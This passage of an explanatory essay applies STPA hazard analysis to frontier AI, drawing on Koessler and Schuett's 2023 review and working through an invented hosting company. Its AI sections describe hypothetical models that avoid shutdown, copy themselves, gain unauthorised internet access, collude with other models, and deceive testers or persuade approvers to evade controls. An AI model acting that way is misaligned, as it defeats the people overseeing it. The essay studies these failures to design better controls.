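# Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to frontier AI models

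## How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of engineering that tries to work out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it in aerospace, and engineers have since applied it to cars, radiotherapy machines and nuclear plants. Its users treat safety as a matter of control. Someone or something has to keep the system within certain limits, and the analyst looks for ways that control could fail. Koessler and Schuett (2023) suggested in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that the companies building the most capable AI models use it too.

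The standard manual, the free *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and her MIT colleague John Thomas (2018), divides the work into four steps. The analyst first decides what must not happen, then diagrams who controls what, looks for commands that could do harm, and finally explains how those commands could come about. The handbook's running example is the wheel brakes of an airliner.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

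STPA is based on a theory of how accidents happen called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson set out in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP competes with the theory that accidents are chains of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the pressure rises, the tank bursts, and fragments hit somebody. If accidents happen this way, engineers can prevent them with stronger parts, spare parts, or a barrier somewhere along the chain.

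Some accidents happen without any part failing. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. The legs also produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew that legs of this kind do this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that stage. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs behaved normally for their type and the software met its requirements, so testing each part alone would not have revealed the problem.

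The *STPA Primer* calls accidents of this sort "component interaction accidents" and distinguishes them from accidents in which a component fails. STAMP covers both. Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts work together and can't be determined from any single part. Studying parts in isolation works well enough if they behave the same alone as together and don't influence one another through feedback loops. Software and human operators regularly violate both conditions.

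In this theory, control keeps an emergent property within limits. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control imposes limits on all of them at once, which no improvement to a single aircraft could do. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulations and insurance policies. An accident happens when the controls together fail to keep the interactions within safe limits, and a broken part is one of many ways that can happen.

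### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, stolen data, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. The stakeholders decide which losses to include. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment.

STPA separates hazards from losses because designers control only some of what leads to a loss. For example, whether a radioactive release from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the location of the nearest city, which the plant's engineers cannot control. They can influence the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. The analyst draws the *system boundary* around the things over which the designers have some control.

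Beginners tend to write hazards badly, so Leveson and Thomas give several rules for writing them. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though it can precede a crash, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it names only one cause. An analyst who starts from it will look for broken brakes and overlook landings in which working brakes never receive a command. Hazards also may not contain the word "unsafe", because the list of hazards is meant to define what unsafe means.

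For the airliner, one hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. This can lead to three losses: death or injury, damage to the aircraft, and unhappy customers. The analyst can split the hazard into narrower ones by asking what someone has to control to prevent it. One of these things is deceleration, so one narrower hazard is that the aircraft does not slow down enough after landing, during taxiing, or after the crew abandons a takeoff.

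A *safety constraint* is a condition that the system must satisfy to avoid a hazard, and it is usually the inverse of that hazard. If the hazard is too little deceleration after landing, the constraint is that the aircraft must decelerate within X seconds of landing, at a rate of at least Y. Leveson and Thomas leave these numbers for the engineers to fill in. They also don't mention brakes, because naming a solution at this stage would rule out alternatives such as reverse thrust.

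### Step two: the control structure and the process model

The *control structure* is a diagram of who or what controls what. A *controller* is a person, team or program that enforces a constraint by issuing commands, called *control actions*. The *controlled process* is whatever the controller acts on. Commands run down the page, and *feedback*, the information a controller receives about the state of what it controls, runs back up. Most elements in the middle of the diagram are both controllers and controlled processes.

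In the braking example, the flight crew is at the top. The Brake System Control Unit is below it, a computer with an *autobrake* function that applies the brakes automatically after landing if the crew has armed it. The wheel brakes are at the bottom. The crew can also brake manually with the pedals. Each controller has responsibilities that trace back to a safety constraint. The unit must brake when the crew asks, brake automatically when armed, and pulse the brakes in a skid. The crew must decide when and how to brake, monitor the braking, and take over manually if the unit malfunctions.

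A downward arrow in this diagram means that a controller can send commands, not that they will be obeyed. Pilots sometimes disregard air traffic control, occasionally for good reason, but the diagram still shows air traffic control above them because it has the authority and the wider view. Similarly, an upward arrow shows a channel for feedback, which may be wrong or never arrive. The later steps examine when commands and feedback fail, although the diagram alone sometimes reveals a fault, such as a controller that can issue a command but has no information on which to base it.

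The most important part of a controller is what Leveson and Thomas call its *process model*, which can't be seen from outside. It consists of the controller's beliefs about the state of what it controls and about anything else that affects its decisions, such as the weather or what another controller is doing. In software, a belief is just a stored value, such as a variable set to "landed" or "in flight". In a person, the process model is a mental model. The controller also has a *control algorithm*, the rule it uses to choose commands based on those beliefs. A pilot's control algorithm consists of training, procedures and judgement.

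A controller acts only on its process model, so it can follow a good rule and still issue a disastrous command if the model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the Mars lander this way. The rule "shut off the engines on the ground" was sound, but signals from the lander's legs caused the process model to record "on the ground" while the lander was still in the air.

Process models go wrong in a limited number of ways. The controller may receive false feedback, misread or ignore true feedback, or receive feedback late or not at all. The designers may also never have provided any. Missing feedback caused a problem at the University of Graz in Austria, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without it,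 the pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to, so strengthening the pedals or reprimanding the pilots would not have addressed the cause.

A controller can also update its process model without feedback, by assuming that its last command took effect. Software engineers can check a program for this assumption, but it is much harder to rule out in people.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

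An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong in its context, mistimed, or of the wrong duration. Analysts check each command in the control structure for these four possibilities. The table gives examples for braking, condensed from Leveson and Thomas's much longer tables.

| Type | Autobrake | Flight crew |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Gives no brake command after landing, although armed | Does not brake by hand when the autobrake brakes too little or not at all |
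| Wrong in its context | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Presses the pedals too hard, and a tyre bursts |
| Mistimed | Brakes too long after touchdown | Brakes before touchdown, and the wheels lock |
| Wrong duration | Stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | Goes on braking until the aircraft stands still on an active runway |

Every entry needs a context, because braking can be safe or dangerous depending on when it happens. Designers would leave out a command that was always dangerous. The context must also describe actual conditions. For example, "the autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a proper entry, but "the autobrake brakes when its process model wrongly shows a landing" is not, because it includes a cause. Wrong beliefs belong in step four, as one possible explanation among others. An analyst who includes them in step three may overlook the other explanations.

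The first entry in the table, where the autobrake gives no command, belongs there even though the pilots can still press the pedals. Leveson and Thomas include it because STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the backup fails too. The crew's failure to brake by hand, which is the case where the backup fails, has its own entry for the same reason.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That may well be right about the types, but a finished table can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the contexts, and the method offers much less of a guarantee there. The analyst then rewrites each entry in the table as a constraint on one controller, much as hazards were turned into constraints in step one. For example, when armed, the autobrake must give the brake command after landing.

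### Step four: loss scenarios

A *loss scenario* describes what could cause an unsafe control action or stop a correct one from working. The analyst starts from an entry in the table and works backwards to its possible causes.

Suppose the armed autobrake gives no brake command after landing. The control unit may have failed or lost power, but a healthy unit could also withhold the brakes if its process model contained the value "the aircraft has already stopped". The analyst then asks how the model could come to contain that value while the aircraft is still rolling. One possible cause is the anti-skid function, because the wheel-speed signal may drop to zero for a moment while anti-skid is operating. A locked wheel on a moving aircraft does have a speed of zero, so the sensor reading can be correct for the wheel while the control unit wrongly concludes that the aircraft has stopped. The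 unit then gives no brake command and the aircraft does not slow down enough, though no component needs to have failed, as with the lander.

The process model could also wrongly show that the aircraft is still in the air. This would happen if no touchdown signal arrived, perhaps because the wheels were skimming over a wet runway and hardly turning, the sensors disagreed after a crosswind landing, or a sensor had broken. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts continue to this level of detail. A designer can't tell what to fix from the label "flawed process model" alone.

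The zero reading gives the control unit false information, but the crew's failure to step in needs a separate explanation. The Handbook's remarks about human controllers suggest one. The pilots armed the autobrake during the approach, and people who have given a command tend to assume that it has taken effect, so the pilots believe the aircraft is braking. If the cockpit has no clear indication to the contrary, or if it has one but they are busy, they will notice late that the aircraft is not slowing. The control unit and the crew are now wrong in different ways, although the crew was supposed to correct the control unit's error.

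Pilots have made mistakes of this kind. When a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the weight switches on the wheels from registering the ground, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and commanded high engine power to stop faster, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) analyses the crash of Asiana flight 214 through the beliefs of the pilot flying. The aircraft was sinking too low and the pilot raised the nose, but the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, left the engines at idle. If the pilot believed the autothrottle would add power, the pilot had no reason to add it by hand.

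People can also make errors when their beliefs about the system are correct. In another of the Handbook's scenarios, the pilots receive a fault warning from the brake unit and understand it correctly, but leave the unit switched on because their procedures never told them to switch it off. Their process model is accurate, but their control algorithm is at fault. A new instruction in the manual could prevent this error, but it would not help a crew that thinks the brakes are working, which would need better displays instead.

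In the remaining scenarios, the command is correct but does not have its intended effect. A control unit may give the brake command when hydraulic pressure has been lost, when someone has switched the brakes to a mode that bypasses the unit, or when water keeps the tires from gripping the road. Commands can also take effect at the wrong time. On one military aircraft, people in the cockpit ordered the bomb bay door to close while a mechanical interlock was holding it open to protect a maintenance worker in its path. When he released the interlock hours later, the old command took effect and the door closed, killing him.

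To cover security as well as safety, the analyst goes back over each of these points and considers how an adversary could cause the same thing. An attacker might, for example, fake the wheel-speed signal or block the brake command. The rest of the method stays the same.

Scenarios are only useful if they lead to a change in the design. To address the zero-speed case, an engineer might require the control unit to check wheel speed against an independent measurement of the aircraft's motion before it treats the aircraft as stopped. To address the crew's case, the engineer might require a display that shows the pilots the aircraft's actual deceleration as well as whether the autobrake is armed.

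Step four, writing scenarios, also depends most on the people doing it. Steps one to three have templates that a reviewer can check entries against, while scenario writing has traditionally relied on prompts and experience. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers may get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Leveson and Thomas say their own list of prompts is almost surely incomplete, warn against using it as a checklist, and recommend bringing in people who know how the system works.

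### Fault trees, FMEA and bow ties

Two older methods look for failures. In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst puts an unwanted event at the top of a diagram and works down, through AND and OR branches, to the failures that could combine to cause it. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst lists the components, the ways each could fail, and what would follow from each failure. Both suit machines whose problems come from broken parts, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, acknowledge that such methods have done very well there. Neither leads naturally to the zero-speed scenario, in which nothing fails. A *bow tie diagram* is closer to STPA because it also concentrates on controls. The unwanted event, such as an aircraft running off the runway, goes in the middle, with causes on the left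 and consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and controls that limit the damage go between the event and its consequences. More elaborate versions add the conditions that could weaken a control. A bow tie is quick to draw and easy to show to a manager, but, as Koessler and Schuett point out, it assumes a straight line from cause to consequence and ignores how causes and controls affect one another. For example, it has no obvious place for an autobrake that makes its own backup less attentive. Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and much more, an empirical claim that needs evidence from people other than the method's developers.

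STPA gives no probabilities. By contrast, an aviation standard includes a sample requirement that a total loss of wheel braking during landing or an abandoned takeoff must happen fewer than five times in ten million flights. An analyst can try to show that valves and pumps with known failure rates meet this requirement. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can show this for a system full of software, because software design errors don't occur randomly at some rate. The software will do the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions recur. They also distrust the estimates that engineers do produce. The maker of one aircraft battery estimated that its cells would vent once in ten million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

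The concern about false precision is reasonable, but without probabilities, a finished STPA is a long list of ways to reach a loss that doesn't separate the likely ones from the far-fetched. Analysts can rank the entries by severity, since each traces back to a loss, but they need another method to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

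## The 2023 proposal to treat an AI model as the controlled system

Koessler and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published their review in July 2023. They went through the risk practices of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, found more than a hundred techniques, and kept ten that might help AI companies prevent catastrophes. They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that lists popular techniques. STPA is not on that list, but they added it because a catastrophe involving AI would probably have technical, economic and political causes that affect one another, and they wanted techniques that can represent such interactions.

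The paper's few pages on STPA sketch two examples of what an AI company might analyse. The examples concern different systems, though internet access comes up in both.

### Two sketches

The first sketch is given as bracketed examples within a general description of the method. The system is a particular model that already interacts with the world, and the concern is what it might tell a user. The second sketch has its own paragraph and is set earlier, when a company is about to train or fine-tune a model of unprecedented capability and its managers want to know whether they could control it.

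| | Model in use | Model about to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| System | A particular model that interacts with the world | The model, the hardware and software used to train it, and the people involved |
| Undesired event or loss | The model tells a user how to build a weapon | The model escapes human control |
| Hazards | Not given | The model avoids shutdown, copies or improves itself, gains internet access, or collaborates with other models |
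| Constraints | No internet access, hard-coded responses, review of use cases | Physical barriers between the hardware and software and both the model and the staff |
| Controllers | Not given | Engineers, researchers and managers; automated mechanisms; other AI systems |
| Control actions and actuators | Not given | Shutdown mechanisms; changes to the model's architecture |
| Sensors | Not given | Tests of the model ("evals") during training |
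| Why control might fail | A researcher comes to believe the model is conscious and secretly gives it internet access | The model deceives or manipulates whoever or whatever controls it |

In the first sketch, one of the three controls does not quite match the undesired event. A researcher defeats this control by connecting the model to the internet, but keeping the model offline does little to stop it from writing out a recipe it learned in training. The control guards against other events, such as the model attacking other computers, which a full analysis would have to list separately.

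The review of use cases is hard to reconcile with the authors' decision to leave out techniques for keeping people reliable at routine work. They left these out because they saw no routine task at AI companies that could end in catastrophe if done badly. At a company with thousands of customers, checking what each one intends to do with the model is routine work, and a careless approval could give access to someone who wants a weapon.

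Koessler and Schuett use some STPA terms imprecisely in the second sketch. An actuator is the mechanism through which a command takes effect, such as a valve in a brake. Changing a model's architecture is a decision engineers make, so it is closer to a control action than to an actuator. Koessler and Schuett also count failures of actuators and sensors as unsafe control actions, although only controllers issue commands. A misleading test result belongs in step four, as a possible reason why an engineer failed to shut the model down. Mixing the two steps makes it easy to stop at "the test failed" without asking which decision depended on the result.

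STPA might add to a bow tie that Koessler and Schuett describe for one of the same events, a model copying itself during or right after training. One cause in the bow tie is that the model persuades somebody to give it access to more hardware. One preventive control is multi-party authentication, which requires several people to approve the access. A simple bow tie stops there, but an STPA analyst would also ask what each approver believes about the request and where that belief came from. If all of them rely on the model's own explanation of why it needs the hardware, one false explanation can mislead them all, and requiring several approvals adds little protection.

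### The case from system safety

Koessler and Schuett cite two earlier authors for the view that STPA suits AI better than other techniques do. One is Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, whose *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. His example is software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs meet some measure of fairness, but if the police already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there. Those arrests become data for the next version of the model, creating a feedback loop that an analyst who looks only at the software will miss.

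Dobbe also sets out four conditions for control. A controller needs a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, a model of how it behaves, and a goal that includes the constraints the controller must enforce. He applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and an automated risk classification system played a part. The system could affect the families, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards among its goals, and did not represent how a false accusation affects a household. Dobbe argues that an analyst who had included those effects in the process model would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and for a proper appeals process.

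Like Leveson and Thomas, Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, starts by distinguishing hardware, which fails at random, from software, which fails because of its design. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she concludes that hardware techniques do not suit AI and that engineers need methods that cover the whole system. She cites STPA as one example of a technique that is "additionally necessary" for analysing emergent behaviour, but bases her proposed framework on a different method, the American military standard MIL-STD-882E.

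Dobbe and Khlaaf therefore support system safety in general more than STPA in particular, and both argue from the nature of AI systems rather than from a trial comparing methods. They also have reservations. Dobbe says it would be naive to expect the methods to carry over straightforwardly, because the flexibility of AI systems makes process models and control structures hard to write. Khlaaf points out that the formal proofs and comprehensive testing that give engineers confidence in ordinary software don't transfer to machine learning. A machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) nevertheless repeats the general argument for system safety in response to the International AI Safety Report.

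### A technique they "encourage"

Koessler and Schuett grade ten techniques on a three-level scale. They strongly recommend risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, which pools expert forecasts. They recommend four others, including the bow tie. STPA gets the lowest grade, "encouraged", along with checklists and cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how one event would change the chances of another.

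The low grade has more to do with how long STPA takes to learn and apply than with doubts about the idea. Koessler and Schuett call its complexity the main limitation and regard the dispute over whether it improves on older techniques as comparatively minor. They advise starting with a bow tie analysis and using STPA to expand on complex issues, perhaps by hiring a consultancy.

This is sensible for a company with little practice in risk assessment, but a bow tie leaves out interactions between causes, so a company that starts with one may not discover that an issue is complex. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, cite the review but set bow ties aside, partly because people may lose control of AI gradually, without a single event to put in the middle of the diagram.

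A risk matrix normally ranks each risk by severity and likelihood. Where nobody can estimate the likelihood, the review also suggests that a company could use vulnerability instead, graded low, medium or high according to whether controls exist and how well they work. An STPA would supply much of that information. The grades would still be judgements, but a reader could trace each one to particular controls and the ways they might fail.

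Koessler and Schuett think STPA will probably help more with controlling AI systems than with aligning them. Aligning a model means giving it the goals its developers want it to have, while controlling it means keeping it within limits even if its goals are wrong. Khlaaf similarly distinguishes alignment, which she treats as a requirement for what the system should do, from safety, which concerns the harm a system may cause even while it does exactly what its designers intended. STPA fits control because analysts use it to examine the constraints on something they assume is dangerous.

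Training complicates this division because it both shapes a model's goals and is an action engineers take on the model based on test results. An analyst can put training in the control structure and ask whether engineers might skip a round of it, run it too late or stop too soon. But engineers can't use STPA to determine which training would produce the right goals. In 2022, Dobbe described building constraints into a model through training as notoriously hard and saw no workable method that scaled, which is one reason he so strongly emphasizes safeguards around the model.

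### Whether a weapon recipe is a loss or a hazard

Koessler and Schuett explain "losses" as undesired events and give the example of a model telling a user how to build a weapon. By Leveson and Thomas's definitions, this output looks more like a hazard than a loss, because nobody has been hurt when the text appears. Whether anybody is hurt later depends on the user's intentions and skill, the materials within reach, and the police, and an AI company has little or no control over these. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assessing the ethics of AI systems, similarly describes a hazard state as one in which no loss has occurred yet but one could follow.

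Disclosing a weapon recipe could arguably be a loss in itself. Stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, and it need not involve injury, so a company whose directors find any such disclosure unacceptable could list it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, goes further and says that a loss occurs whenever something a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated.

Whether the analyst classifies "the model discloses a weapon recipe" as a loss or a hazard affects the rest of the analysis. If it is a loss, instructions for a crude firearm and for a nerve agent rank equally unless the analyst splits the entry. Classifying it as a hazard requires the analyst to trace the disclosure to deaths and injuries, which shows the difference in scale.

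Treating the recipe as a hazard, rather than as the end of the analysis, also leaves room for controls that act afterwards. Leveson and Thomas allow constraints of the form "if the hazard occurs, then something must limit the damage". For example, when two aircraft come too close together, something must detect this and prevent a collision. After a model has given out a recipe, the company might have to notice the exchange, suspend the account, preserve the records and alert the authorities.

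On the other hand, an analyst who calls the recipe a loss must look for hazards that come before it. One might be that an unvetted customer can use a model capable of writing the recipe. This draws attention to who has access, which could be neglected in an analysis of outputs alone.

It is probably best to list the recipe as a hazard and link it to several losses, including deaths and damage to the company's reputation. Unvetted access can then appear in step four as part of the explanation. The same ambiguity affects the second sketch, where the loss is the model's escape from human control. An escape is a loss for the company, which no longer controls its own system, but it is closer to a hazard for everyone else, since the deaths or damage may still be avoidable. Carlucci and colleagues deal with this by separating losses to the developer from losses to society.

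### Where the user belongs

If the system in the first sketch is the model alone, its boundary is too narrow. It would exclude the staff who review use cases and the engineers who write hard-coded responses, although the company controls them at least as directly as it controls the model. The second sketch avoids this problem by including the people involved in training.

Users are harder to place inside or outside the system boundary. A company can refuse, limit or close a user's account, but it cannot control what the user wants or does outside the service. Leaving users outside the boundary makes them part of the environment. Because STPA assumes a worst-case environment, the analyst then has to assume a user who wants to build a weapon and is able to. This is a reasonable precaution when analyzing deliberate misuse.

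It works less well when the harm comes from ordinary use. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state and switched off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars. The devices had worked as designed, and the company could not control the ferries, but it could have asked where customers take their cars.

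Dobbe would draw a wider system boundary. In the policing example, he includes the places the data comes from and the places where officers use the tool, because the analysis would otherwise miss the discrimination. One objection is that a boundary this wide makes the company answerable for things it can't change. It also makes the diagram very large.

The analyst can split the user's role across the system boundary. The account, its permissions and what the person types go inside, because the company can act on all of them. What the person does with the answers stays outside, where the analyst assumes the worst. The user then appears twice in the control structure, as someone whose access the company controls and as someone who instructs the model. The split depends on how the company supplies the model. If anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer, the company has little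 control over users after the release, and the analysis is mostly limited to the decision to release it.

Two competent analysts could still draw the line in different places. Dobbe adds that the choice is partly political, because methods of this kind can give more power to whoever draws the diagram. He wants the people at risk of harm to have a say in the design. In the weapon example, a company that consulted only its customers and staff would leave those people out.

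### A model that is both process and controller

In the first sketch, the model is the system to be controlled. Dobbe describes AI systems as controllers because the systems he has in mind make or inform decisions about people. A model can be a controller and a controlled system at the same time, like the airliner's brake control unit.

A model that only answers questions is easy to draw as a controlled process. Once it can run code, send email or change a database, it belongs in the middle of the diagram, with the developer and the user above it and its tools below. The analyst can then examine its commands to those tools as they would a pilot's commands. Suppose a user asks a model to delete some old test files. If the feedback the model receives doesn't distinguish the test folder from the live one, it may delete the wrong files even though every tool works correctly. An analyst who had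 drawn the model only as a controlled process would have had no reason to examine that feedback.

Leveson and Thomas give a military example of a controller that changes a command before passing it on. A Navy pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot's command was correct and the missile launched properly, but the software's decision to substitute a live missile created the danger. An AI model that chooses how to carry out an instruction makes many such intermediate decisions, and the user may see none of them.

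An AI model is harder to analyse as a controller than autobrake software is. An engineer can look up the variable in which a brake computer stores "landed", but nobody can read a language model's process model or control algorithm that way. STPA has always had this problem with people. Analysts can't read a pilot's mind, so they consider what the pilot might believe and what feedback could lead to that belief. They can do the same for a model, but they have less to go on, because they know from experience how tired or busy people go wrong and know less about how a model might.

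The model in Koessler and Schuett's second sketch might also deceive the people who test it. A locked wheel may send a misleading speed signal, but not in order to keep the brakes off. If the model is deceptive, feedback is least reliable when the controllers need it most. An analyst can then use STPA's extension to security and treat the model as the adversary. If the model persuades an engineer to do something, the engineer is still above it in the control diagram, so the analyst has to record the persuasion as feedback that gave the engineer a false belief. Even accurate feedback may come too late, since, as Barrett and colleagues note, differences in speed between people and AI make errors of timing and duration especially hard to prevent.

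### Defining an undesired output

A hazard described as an "undesired output" has the same defect as one described as "unsafe". The reader learns that somebody objects to the output, but not what the output is.

The phrase is hard to replace with something definite because a model can produce almost any text, and the same text can be harmless or dangerous. For example, a farmer and a poisoner may ask the same question about a pesticide. Dobbe calls large language models unsafe by design because they are so complex and flexible and because it is so hard to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.

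STPA can handle actions whose safety depends on context, such as braking in an aircraft, where sensors distinguish a landing from a takeoff. Applying it to a model is harder because the model has no sensor for the user's intentions, and the user can lie about them.

Khlaaf proposes narrowing the range of uses. She borrows the term *operational design domain* from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions a vehicle is designed for, such as motorways in clear weather. Without such a domain, she argues, a general-purpose model has too many applications for a risk assessment to be feasible. She would have developers assess each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

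Use-case review therefore also defines which outputs are out of place. If a reviewer approves a model for answering a bank's customers, any instructions for making explosives are out of place, whoever asks for them. For a chemistry laboratory, the reviewer would have to distinguish more finely between acceptable and unacceptable instructions, but a chemist could help. The approach helps least with a general chatbot, which companies sell because people can use it for almost anything.

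For a general chatbot, the analyst can define hazards by what a user has obtained from the service as a whole. One hazard might be that a user has received enough help to make a named class of weapon. Specialists would have to decide how much help is enough, just as Leveson and Thomas leave the required rate of deceleration to the engineers. This wording covers a user who spreads the request over twenty innocent-looking questions, which a rule about single answers would miss. The company then needs feedback that links a user's conversations, and a user can break that link by using several accounts.

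The hazards in the second sketch look easier to specify, because investigators can often establish whether a model has copied itself to another machine. Other hazards in the sketch are out of date, because many companies now deliberately give their models internet access or have several models work together. A useful product now needs these conditions, just as an aircraft needs to be in flight, so they no longer qualify as hazards under Leveson and Thomas's rules. An analyst today would have to list the connections the company permits and define the hazard as a connection outside that list.

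## A worked analysis of a hosted model with three controls

This example uses an invented company that hosts a general-purpose model. Customers reach the model over the internet, and the company's own staff run it on internal projects, where it can use tools such as a code editor and a command line. The company relies on the controls in Koessler and Schuett's first sketch: no internet access, hard-coded responses and review of use cases. The tables are simplified illustrations that no developer has published. Examples of real companies' practices from 2026 show what form each control takes now.

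Starting from a single use, as Khlaaf advises, would make the analysis easier. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, chose a tool that answers questions about military planning orders, each more than a hundred pages long. He then asked which of the many recommendations on AI safety mattered for that tool. The company in this example sells its model for almost any purpose, so it first has to decide which harms to analyse.

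### Losses, hazards and constraints

The system consists of the model, the filter on its answers, the customers' accounts, the internal network and the staff who run all of these. The boundary excludes what customers do with the answers. The stakeholders agree on three losses.

| Label | Loss |
|---|---|
| L-1 | People die or suffer injury |
| L-2 | Someone steals or damages data or computers, the company's or anyone else's |
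| L-3 | Customers lose a service they depend on |

The analyst then lists five hazards, notes which losses each can lead to, and turns each one round to get a constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The service has given a customer enough help to make a weapon of a class the company has named | L-1 | SC-1: The service must not give any customer that much help |
| H-2: The service has given a customer a working attack on computers the customer has no right to test | L-1, L-2 | SC-2: The service must not give customers working attacks on such computers |
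| H-3: An internal model has a network connection that is not on the permitted list | L-1, L-2 | SC-3: Internal models must have only the connections on the list |
| H-4: An internal model can change systems that its task does not involve | L-2, L-3 | SC-4: Internal models must be able to change only the systems their task involves |
| H-5: A customer cannot get answers to requests within its approved use | L-1, L-3 | SC-5: Customers must get answers to requests within their approved use |

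H-1 and H-2 are undesired outputs, while H-3 and H-4 concern the model's surroundings when staff run it internally. H-5 belongs in a safety analysis because, without it, a filter that blocked every answer would count as perfectly safe. A hospital's security team may need the model's help while attackers are inside the hospital's network, and a refusal then could contribute to a death.

SC-5 therefore conflicts with SC-1 and SC-2. An analyst can use STPA to identify this conflict, but the company still has to decide how many defenders it is willing to refuse for each attacker it stops.

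A list of five hazards is manageable. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, because a reviewer has trouble seeing what is missing from a longer list.

The company also needs to know what to do if a constraint is violated, so the analyst writes a second-level constraint for two of the five.

| Constraint | If it happens anyway, then |
|---|---|
| SC-2, on attacks | The company must detect it within X hours, withdraw the customer's access and warn the owner of the target |
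| SC-3, on connections | The company must detect it within X minutes, close the connection, stop the run and establish what passed through |

X should depend on how quickly harm could follow. In the generic AI developer that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents, a human reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. If the company sets X to five minutes in the constraint on connections, it can see that this review would come too late and that it needs an automatic cut-off.

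Carlucci and colleagues add a third level for losses that have already occurred. If a model has used more permissions than its task required, they would have the developer revoke any credentials the model derived, remove the accounts it created and restore the settings it changed. An analyst who stopped at the second level could easily forget these changes, since they remain in place after the model has stopped.

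### Who controls what

Leadership is at the top of the control structure, above the safety team, the infrastructure team and the access reviewers. The safety team controls the filter between the model and the customer. The infrastructure team controls the network around the model. For internal runs, an employee takes the customer's place.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
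|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Approves or pauses the release of a model | Test results, reports from the teams | How capable the model is, and whether the safeguards match |
| Safety team | Sets the filter's rules | Samples of exchanges, customers' complaints | Which requests are dangerous, and how often the filter errs |
| Infrastructure team | Blocks connections outside the permitted list | Connection logs, tests from inside the network | Which connections are open now |
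| Access reviewers | Grant access; withdraw access | Applications, identity checks, usage reports | Who the customer is, and what the customer does with the model |
| Automated filter | Replaces an answer with a fixed reply | The text of the exchange, the account's level of access | Whether the exchange belongs to a forbidden category |
| Model | Calls a tool | Instructions, results from tools | What the task is, and what state the files are in |
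| Customer or employee | Instructs the model | The model's answers | What the model can do and has done |

The feedback column takes the most thought. Leveson and Thomas fill it by working backwards from each controller's responsibilities. For each responsibility, they ask what the controller must believe correctly to carry it out, then what information could support that belief. For example, the access reviewers must withdraw access when a customer's use changes, so they need to know the customer's current use. An application form describes only what the customer planned to do, so the table also lists usage reports as feedback for the reviewers.

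The table contains eight control actions, two of which belong to the reviewers. None of them stops the run, although the second-level constraint on connections requires somebody to do so. Leadership can pause a release, but that probably takes a meeting. The infrastructure team can cut a connection, but the model keeps running with its remaining access. The company needs a stop command, a person or program that can issue it, and a source of information good enough for them to issue it in time.

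### Network isolation

For a hosted model, "no internet access" has to mean that the model cannot open connections of its own, because customers still send it requests and receive its answers over the internet. The company can enforce this fairly strictly for a model that only answers questions. This is harder to enforce during internal runs, because a model that writes software may need to download packages, read documentation and access the code it is changing.

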